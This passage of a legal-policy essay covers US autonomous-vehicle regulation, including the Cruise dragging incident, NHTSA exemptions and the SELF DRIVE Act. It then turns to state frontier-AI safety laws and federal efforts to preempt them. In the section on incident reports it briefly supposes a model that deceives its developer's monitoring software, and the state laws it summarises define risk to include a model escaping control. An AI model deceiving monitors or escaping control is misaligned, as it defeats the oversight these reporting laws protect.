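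The study shows that state laws varied but does not explain why. It discusses theories of how policies spread, such as states learning from each other and competing for business, but does not test them statistically. It also does not measure what the differences cost companies or whether stricter states had fewer crashes. Its categories are loose. The commercial laws include an Indiana change to fuel taxes and a Connecticut power to enter private land to restore rail service, neither of which would burden a company developing a self-driving car. The study also names Illinois as a leader in research and development, although its table lists no laws for the state.

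A count of subjects also doesn't show whether a law is strict or permissive. Florida's law on operators lets people use their phones in a self-driving car, while California's restricts phone use, yet each counts as one law on operators. Arizona's most important decisions are missing from a count of legislation because Ducey made them by executive order. The study is therefore better evidence of how many states had legislated than of how differently they treated the companies.

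## Self-driving cars without a federal statute, 2019 to 2026

Waymo began selling rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, the month the AV START Act died in the Senate. Congress has not passed a statute on automated driving. The states have therefore decided where driverless cars may carry passengers, while NHTSA has adapted the powers Congress gave it to regulate ordinary cars.

### Where driverless services started

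Waymo kept employees at the wheel on most trips until October 2020, when it opened fully driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area. Arizona required little more than a written statement that the cars met the state's conditions. California required two permits, one from its DMV for the vehicle and one from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. In June 2022 Cruise, which General Motors controlled, became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only at night and in part of the city. In August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. San Francisco's fire chief had complained that stalled cars were getting in the way of her crews, but the city had no power to refuse the expansion.

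Waymo has since opened in Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami and other cities. Texas, Georgia and Florida did not require a special safety permit when Waymo arrived. United for Autonomy (2026), an industry coalition, told Congress in January that AVs had driven more than 145 million miles on American roads. Waymo drove most of those miles, and in February it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week.

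In November 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 cars, including roughly 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area and 700 in Los Angeles. About two-thirds of the country's largest driverless fleet therefore operated in California, the state with the most demanding permit requirements. Those requirements evidently did not keep Waymo out, though the company might not have been willing to meet them for a smaller and poorer market.

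### Crash data

The best published comparisons come from Waymo's own researchers. In 2025 they compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars.

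These differences are too large to dismiss, even though the company has an interest in them. People often fail to report minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how often human drivers have them, but far fewer serious injuries go unrecorded. There is not yet enough data to tell whether the cars prevent deaths. U.S. traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so ordinary traffic would have produced only one or two deaths over the industry's 145 million.

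Crash rates also leave out some of what worries cities, because a fleet can have few crashes and still make a particular mistake for which a human driver would lose his license. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

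### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing Market Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

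More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and its statements to journalists, which described the first impact and the braking. In video calls with officials, Cruise staff played or tried to play the footage over a poor internet connection but did not mention the dragging aloud. The California DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV everything on October 3. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed bad judgment and hostility toward regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators.

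On October 24 California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it judged the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Cruise was also running driverless cars in Arizona and Texas, and Texas, which had no permit to suspend, still allowed them. Two days after the DMV's suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere.

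The other consequences took longer:

| Date | Action | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to correct the software | None |
| June 2024 | CPUC settlement for withholding information | $112,500 |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA consent order for incomplete crash reports, with extra reporting for at least two years | $1.5 million |
| November 14, 2024 | Agreement with federal prosecutors, in which Cruise admits submitting a false report | $500,000 |

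The government penalties came to about $2.1 million. The press reported that Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, so state tort law cost the company several times as much as the penalties. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. The state could act that quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas NHTSA had no permit to withdraw and took almost a year to impose its fine. But California learned of the dragging through a tip from another agency, not from its own first meeting with Cruise. Federal prosecutors could punish a false report long after the cars had left the road. Cruise also had to keep its accounts to several regulators consistent, which it would not have had to do with only one.

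### Crash reports and recalls

Cruise broke NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 about two years after the agency issued it in June 2021. The order requires companies to report crashes involving AVs and cars with partial automation. NHTSA has amended it several times, and in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Brooks (2026), who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee that the order was a powerful enforcement tool, but complained that companies could redact too much and that NHTSA could revoke the order at any time.

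The reporting order is a demand for information made under the agency's power to investigate. Because it is not a safety standard, it does not trigger section 30103, and California can keep requiring its own crash reports.

A recall does not displace state law. A company can often repair a whole AV fleet within days through a software update, but a state may still suspend its permit after the recall. Recalls also come late, because NHTSA generally has to wait for evidence of a defect, while a state that issues permits can ask questions before the cars go into service.

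### Steering wheels and brake pedals

NHTSA has moved faster on what a driverless car must contain. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, so it cannot certify that the vehicle meets every federal motor vehicle safety standard. In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, which it used to offer free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. On July 30, 2026 the agency granted a commercial exemption. According to the magazine Reason, it lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

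Zoox can put at most 5,000 exempted cars on the road nationwide before it needs another exemption or a rule change. NHTSA granted Nuro a similar exemption in 2020 for small delivery vehicles with no room for people, but Zoox's is the first for a driverless vehicle that carries passengers.

The exemption does not entitle Zoox to drive on a state's roads. California accepts an exemption in place of full compliance, but Zoox still needs state permits to charge fares there. If another state banned cars without steering wheels, Zoox could argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a federal agency had deliberately allowed the design. A court might answer that NHTSA had permitted Zoox only to sell the car.

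In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring manual brake pedals in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that the agency would keep the performance requirements and drop the parts that dictate design. The vehicles would still have to stop within the required distance. The change would help Tesla, which plans to sell its Cybercab without traditional controls. Unlike an exemption, it would have no cap on the number of vehicles and no end date.

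This proposal would also affect the states more. A federal standard would still cover braking, so section 30103 would probably prevent a state from requiring a pedal. NHTSA told Reason that it also plans to drop requirements for shifters, windshield wipers and defrosters where only a human driver needs them. The agency could thus use the preemption clause Congress wrote in 1966 to stop most states from requiring human controls.

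### A federal standard for driving

States remain free to regulate how well software drives because no federal standard covers it. NHTSA plans to write one. Morrison said the agency would first ask the public which "behavioral competencies" an AV needs, then devise tests for them, and finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA has also entered a three-year partnership with an arm of SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation. The $5 million project is meant to gather data for a national standard and replace what NHTSA calls a patchwork of state rules.

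If NHTSA finishes, the effect on states could be considerable. For example, if it adopted a test of whether an AV gives way to a fire engine, California could enforce the same test but not a stricter one. The state could presumably still penalize a car that blocked a fire engine in traffic, because that would be enforcing a rule about conduct on the road. Companies would argue over the boundary between performance and conduct, since an AV that breaks a traffic law usually does so because of how its software performs.

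The schedule is optimistic. In 2021 Congress ordered a standard for automatic emergency braking, and carmakers may not have to meet it until 2031. A standard for driving in general is harder to write, because the law requires objective criteria and much of good driving depends on judgment.

On September 3, 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy published a national AV strategy. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists four aims: safety, including the first standards for AV competency; regulatory certainty; innovation; and travel across state lines. Like NHTSA's 2016 advice, the strategy does not bind states, but it shows them which binding rules the department intends to write.

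### Texas and California in 2026

Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017 with few conditions and barred its cities from adding any. In 2025 its legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires a company to get authorization from the state's DMV before it operates commercially with no human driver. The company must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and stop safely after a failure. It must also give the state a plan for police and firefighters dealing with the vehicles. The requirement took effect in May 2026.

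Texas still relies on companies' own assurances and, unlike California, does not collect disengagement reports. But its DMV can now suspend or revoke an authorization when a vehicle endangers the public, which it could not do when Cruise was driving in Austin. Texas made this move toward California's system without federal instruction.

California was loosening its rules at the same time. It had been the only state to prohibit large driverless vehicles, in part because unions objected, until its DMV adopted rules for autonomous trucks in April 2026. In August the Teamsters union sued the DMV and other state agencies (DiFeliciantonio 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The union argues that the state adopted the rules improperly and that they threaten hundreds of thousands of union jobs, and it wants the court to stop the DMV from enforcing them. Its case relies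 on limits to the state agencies' own powers, not on federal preemption. If the union wins, a company that wants to run driverless trucks from Arizona to the port of Los Angeles could still lose its route.

California has also given police a way to respond when a driverless car breaks a traffic law and there is nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, under a statute passed in 2024, officers can issue a notice to the company, which must pass it to the DMV.

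Cities have less influence. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports complaints including traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage. San Francisco cannot license or ban robotaxis because California reserves those decisions for the state. Its leaders instead support a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat. Supporters told ABC7 San Francisco that the bill would set nationwide standards to keep AVs from impeding emergency crews (*New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). A federal rule could give such a city protection that its state had not provided.

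Washington, D.C., controls its own permits. On November 12, a committee of its council voted down a bill to allow driverless taxis (Bash 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). This is the kind of decision the industry most wants Congress to override.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

In January 2026, Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft of a new SELF DRIVE Act, which Latta introduced on February 5 as H.R. 7390. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require a manufacturer to write a "safety case" before selling an AV. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. It would have to describe the car's hardware and software, the conditions the car can drive in and how it responds to a potential crash. It would also have to explain how the car detects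 pedestrians, obeys traffic laws and comes to a safe stop.

The manufacturer would keep the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request, but nobody outside the company would have to read or approve it before the car went on sale. Brooks called the arrangement "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves, grade themselves" and never hand in, which was a slight exaggeration because NHTSA could demand to see it. NHTSA would have to turn the safety case requirement into a safety standard by September 30, 2027, but if it missed the deadline it would only have to explain the delay to Congress.

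The preemption clause differs a good deal from the one the House passed in 2017:

| | 2017 House bill | 2026 House bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws barred | Any law on an AV's design, construction or performance that is not identical to a federal standard | Laws that prohibit "in whole or in part" making, selling or introducing an AV, and laws that require manufacturers to report serious crashes |
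| Condition for the bar | None | For bans on sale, the manufacturer must have a safety case |
| State powers expressly kept | Include traffic, registration, insurance, licensing and crash investigations | Include traffic, registration, insurance, inspections and congestion, but not licensing or crash investigations |
| Most exempted vehicles per manufacturer | Rising to 100,000 a year | Unchanged, at 2,500 a year |

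The 2026 clause looks narrower because it mostly concerns bans on sale, but its reach depends on the words "in part". California's rule that an AV must save sensor data from before a crash does not ban any company's cars, but a company that ignores the rule cannot get a permit, so a manufacturer would call it a partial prohibition. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, predicted that the bill would override much existing state regulation, case by case. Sidley also noted that the clause restricts state laws on making and selling cars, which leaves room for laws on cars already in use, such as a power to revoke an operating license.

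The Cruise case shows why that reading matters. If the gap is real, California could still have suspended Cruise. But if "introducing" a vehicle into commerce includes operating it as a taxi, Cruise could have argued that it had a safety case and that the suspension was void. The list of protected powers omits licensing, which would have helped Cruise because a driverless permit is the closest thing a robotaxi has to a driver's license.

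The bill would also have given California less information. It would bar states from requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes, and would instead give states access to a federal database. A company would have to file its report within 30 days of a crash or ten days of learning about it, whichever was later. Cruise could have waited to report until November 1, a week after the actual suspension. States would also have to keep the information they received confidential, although NHTSA would publish some of it. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) noted that the January draft had allowed only 20 days and had also required a report whenever police filed one.

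The 2026 bill avoids the wording on lawsuits that drew criticism in the Senate's 2017 bill. It preserves common-law liability "notwithstanding" the ban on state laws. Brooks, testifying about the January draft, still found the savings language ambiguous. A company could also still argue conflict preemption, as Honda did in *Geier*. Unlike the December 2018 draft, the bill does not ban arbitration clauses.

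### Supporters, opponents and the transport bill

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the carmakers' trade association and the AV industry's association support the bill. Waymo and Tesla asked the Senate in February for federal standards, and a Tesla executive complained of uncertainty from differing state rules, according to The Washington Times (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted AV rules in the highway bill that Congress was due to pass in 2026. In *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*, the committee blames the patchwork of state rules for slowing adoption. The industry's growth in California and Texas suggests that the patchwork has burdened companies more than it has blocked them, except in places that forbid driverless service altogether.

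Consumer groups opposed the draft in a joint letter, *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026), which called its preemption clause "vague and incredibly broad". Brooks argued that preemption normally protects a federal rule from conflicting state rules, but that this bill would preempt state law without any federal rule on how safely an AV must drive. The version Latta introduced answered part of the criticism by listing traffic law, insurance and other matters as state powers. Carney, a conservative columnist, argues in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026) that lawyers who profit from crashes are the biggest obstacle. Trial lawyers did help defeat the 2018 bill, but the objections in the House this year were mostly about state authority and crash data.

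On February 10 a House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, whereas the full committee had approved the earlier bill unanimously in 2017. Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, though she predicted that Congress would eventually agree on a bipartisan law, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since the February vote. In May the full committee approved a broader vehicle safety bill by 48 to 1, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026), but H.R. 7390 was not among the bills it advanced. The January draft of the broader bill would have raised the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles, but the approved version had no major AV provisions.

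Legislation on autonomous trucks did better. On May 22, the House Transportation Committee, which oversees how trucking companies operate, approved a highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 to 2. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill's provisions on autonomous trucks, though its title is premature because only the committee had voted. DOT would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that their trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers. Any truck carrying placarded hazardous materials and any vehicle carrying mainly children would need a person aboard. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States and hold the proper license.

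The truck bill would extend existing preemption law to autonomous trucks. Under that law, DOT can review a state truck safety rule that is stricter than the federal one and block it if it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. California's truck rules could survive such a review if the state had good evidence for them. The SELF DRIVE Act would give a state no comparable chance to defend a stricter rule. That difference and the protections for workers probably help explain why the truck bill attracted Democrats and the SELF DRIVE Act lost its Democratic sponsor.

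The highway bill has critics too. Davis (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, said that the full House had never voted on the bill and was unlikely to before the new Congress. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported safety advocates' objection that it would let companies deploy untested AVs quickly. But Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the Transportation Committee from January, said in November that he would not start from scratch, so the truck provisions are likely to return in 2027. H.R. 7390 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will need a new bill and, in a Democratic House, a Democratic sponsor.

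## State AI safety laws and the attempts to block them, 2025 to 2026

Congress has never told a federal agency to write safety standards for AI models, so no equivalent of section 30103 prevented state legislatures from addressing catastrophic risk. California acted first. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. Exactly a year later he signed a less demanding bill, SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes the new law as requiring transparency and incident reports and protecting whistleblowers.

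New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill too vague but signed it in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the act into line with California's. They removed the ban on release. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also started from the California text.

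### What the three laws require

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three statutes, and the main terms are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
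| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
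| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

All three laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

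The developer writes its own safety framework. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), the framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The state does not set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company may choose a weak framework, but it breaks the law if it publishes none or ignores the one it has published. Carmakers also certify their own products, but they certify them against standards that NHTSA wrote.

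Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor reports on whether a company has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules, not on whether its models are safe. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement to operate in Illinois. This requirement resembles California's permits for autonomous vehicles, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the act gives the state no power to reject a company because its models are dangerous.

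The differences between the three states' laws may matter little in practice for incident reports. Suppose a developer learns that a model it uses internally has deceived the company's monitoring software in a way that reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. All three states require a report, California within 15 days and the others within 72 hours. The company will hurry to write one report within 72 hours and send it to all three, which makes the strictest deadline the national one in effect.

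Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model emerging from these statutes. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states together account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). State laws could still diverge. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, and a fourth state could copy the definitions but add a duty that conflicts with those in the other three.

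New York and Illinois also prepared for federal rules by letting a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow in place of some or all of the state's requirements. Illinois requires the federal document to include independent audits. A developer that chooses this option but doesn't comply with the federal document violates the Illinois act, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable there. Carmakers objected in 2016 when California's DMV tried something similar with NHTSA's voluntary safety letter, but in Illinois the developer chooses whether to follow the federal document. In June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins thinks a federal scheme would have to add audits, incident reports and risk assessments to qualify for designation.

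### Colorado and the wider range of state laws

Frontier safety is a small part of state AI law. Legislators introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). These laws differ from one another much more than the three safety statutes do. For example, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, Connecticut employers have had to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI was involved. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is therefore stronger for companies that use AI in hiring or lending than for the few that train frontier models.

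Colorado passed the broadest early statute in 2024. Its AI Act required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in how a system affects people of different races or sexes. After businesses objected, the legislature postponed the start to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, a law on automated decision-making technology that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for October 26.

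### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under one clause, no state or locality could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems for ten years (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The clause exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. It contained no federal safety duties, whereas the 2017 AV bills had at least required companies to report to NHTSA.

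Hung argues that the clause strained the Constitution because it displaced state law "regardless of whether there was an actual conflict" with federal law. But that objection would also apply to many valid express preemption clauses, which often displace state rules that do not conflict with federal law, as one did with California's slaughterhouse rules. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) raises a more serious problem.

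In 1992 Congress barred states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey later repealed some of its own prohibitions, and the sports leagues sued. Seven justices held that Congress cannot tell a state legislature what to enact or what not to enact. The leagues defended the statute as ordinary preemption, but its ban on authorizing betting applied only to states. It gave no one a federal right to take bets and put no federal duty on anyone who did.

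The moratorium was also worded as a command to states, and the bill imposed nothing on AI companies. Supporters can fairly reply that the Airline Deregulation Act is worded the same way and that the Supreme Court approved it in *Murphy*. On that view, the moratorium would have given developers a federal right to build and sell AI free of state regulation. Congress has also barred state taxes on internet access since 1998 without putting a federal tax in their place. If a right to be free of state regulation is enough to support preemption, the moratorium was probably valid.

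Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy* more strictly, as requiring a federal scheme that regulates the private actors. The airline statute also fits their reading, because airlines that gained the right to set their own fares still had to follow the FAA's safety rules and federal rules against unfair practices. AI developers would have had no comparable federal regulator. The Supreme Court has not decided how much federal regulation is enough, but a drafter can largely avoid the question by writing the clause as a right of developers and giving them at least a few real duties.

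The Senate turned the ban into a condition on new broadband money, mostly because its own rules limit what a budget bill may contain. A state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. This version was easier to defend under *Murphy* but no more popular. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it would not protect children and musicians. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once they had lost, but it shows that few senators wanted to defend a ban with nothing in its place.

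That autumn, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. The AV bill's sponsors had also looked for a must-pass bill to attach their proposal to in 2018. President Trump called for a single federal standard, while state attorneys general from both parties objected. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill was not the right place for preemption, and the final text left it out.

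### The executive order of December 11, 2025

Days later the President signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He gave three reasons for acting against state laws: fifty different regimes make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups; some states force companies to build ideological bias into models; and some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The order calls for Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until it does, directs federal officials to act against the most onerous state laws.

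The argument about start-ups fits the frontier laws poorly. The laws' main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and few start-ups can afford to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The order does not void any state law, and it requires officials to carry it out consistently with existing law. The legislative recommendation it requested could not propose preempting state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, or most state laws on data centers. These exceptions do not bind the officials who choose which state laws to challenge in court.

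The President's best argument for more direct power would rest on foreign affairs, since the order describes a race with adversaries. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the law interfered with the President's handling of Holocaust claims. That was a disclosure law, as SB 53 largely is, and no statute preempted it. But the President had signed agreements on those claims with Germany, Austria and France. An executive order about competitiveness is a much weaker source of federal policy, and *Hencely* makes courts less likely to accept a general federal interest as a substitute for a stronger one.

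### The litigation task force

The order's most direct tool is a group of Justice Department lawyers whose only duty is to challenge state AI laws. The Attorney General created the group in a January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The order suggests the group argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful.

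The preemption argument has little legal support. No federal regulation governs how a developer assesses catastrophic risk, so a company can obey SB 53 without breaking any federal duty. The truckmakers in *Freightliner v. Myrick* were in a similar position because a court had suspended the federal standard. To win, the department would need to find an existing rule that covers the same subject or show that Congress deliberately left it unregulated, but Congress's main decision on the question was to strike the moratorium.

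*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened the commerce argument. California bars the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and produce almost none of it, so the law mostly affects farmers in other states. The producers argued that a state may not control commerce outside its borders, and that the costs to the national market outweighed any local benefit. They did not claim that California favored its own farmers. All nine justices rejected a nearly automatic rule against state laws with effects elsewhere. Five also rejected the cost argument, though for differing reasons. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a company selling in many states must normally follow each one's laws.

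The frontier laws do not favor local companies either. California's law falls most heavily on California companies, since several of the leading developers are based there. Supporters of the order can point out that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Iowa, but a developer trains one model for everyone, so a state rule about training affects the whole country in a way that a rule about selling pork does not. Four justices in *Ross* would also have let the pork producers try to prove that the burden was excessive.

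This is the best version of the commerce argument. It would be strong against a state that forbade a training method, but it is weak against laws that require documents, because a company can publish a framework in California without changing the model it sells in Texas. The similarity of the three statutes also keeps the extra cost low.

The department relied on neither argument in its first cases. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, to stop the AI Act before it took effect (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026)). The department joined the suit on April 24. This appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

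The Justice Department argued that Colorado's act violated the Equal Protection Clause because companies could prevent unintended racial disparities only by treating people differently by race, and because the act exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. A court that accepted the first argument would also cast doubt on part of federal civil rights law, which has long made employers liable for some unintended disparities in hiring.

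No court seems to have ruled on the theory. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI Act against xAI until the judge decided whether to block it. The legislature repealed the act three weeks after the Justice Department joined the case. Mills reported in October that enforcement was still suspended and the case was continuing.

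The administration wanted the repeal, but it is less clear that the lawsuit caused it. Colorado's legislators had already delayed the act once and were working on changes before xAI sued.

The second case went worse for xAI. Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" people by producing realistic images of intimate body parts not shown in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, claiming that the ban violated the First Amendment, and the Justice Department filed in its support in August (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

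On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he reasoned that xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue, that it had not shown irreparable harm, and that the public interest favored the state. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships favored Minnesota (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI appealed the same day. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, so the ruling gives other states little guidance on the First Amendment, but it shows that federal support does not excuse a late challenge.

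Neither case concerned the frontier laws, but the most likely challenge to those laws would also rely on the First Amendment. The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, a description that fits SB 53 better than Colorado's act. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) gives this argument some support. In that case, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, because it thought the state was forcing them to speak on contested political questions.

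Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is closer to a product safety question, and courts have usually let states require factual statements about products. But a company's estimate of catastrophic risk is partly opinion, so a court might uphold the requirement to report incidents and still object to some of the published assessments. The rule against false statements is less open to challenge because all three laws excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time.

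### Broadband money and other grants

The order's second tool is federal funding. It directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous state AI laws within 90 days, and to make the listed states ineligible for the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment money that remains after paying to build networks. S&P Global (2026) put that money at billions of dollars and expected the list to guide federal lawsuits as well. Other agencies were to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it received the money.

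The list was due on March 11. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described it on April 24 as something the department had been due to publish, which suggests that it was late. Until the list was published, no state could lose broadband money for having a law on it.

Vehicle law has a precedent for this method. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and every state eventually adopted a drinking age of 21. The Supreme Court upheld the condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), but required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. The drinking-age condition was related to highway money because drunk teenagers driving across state lines to buy alcohol were a danger on federal highways.

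Congress wrote the condition on highway money, but it has written no such condition on AI laws, and its 2021 broadband statute does not mention them. The Commerce Department can argue that the statute gives it discretion over how states spend the leftover funds, and that inconsistent AI rules would discourage the services that run on the new networks, a connection the order told it to explain. A court would probably find the link between a rural fiber cable and a frontier developer's incident report weak. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and federal law may allow little. But a governor might still prefer a weaker AI bill to years of litigation over money the state needs, so the threat can work even if the department never wins in court.

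### Requests to the FCC and the FTC

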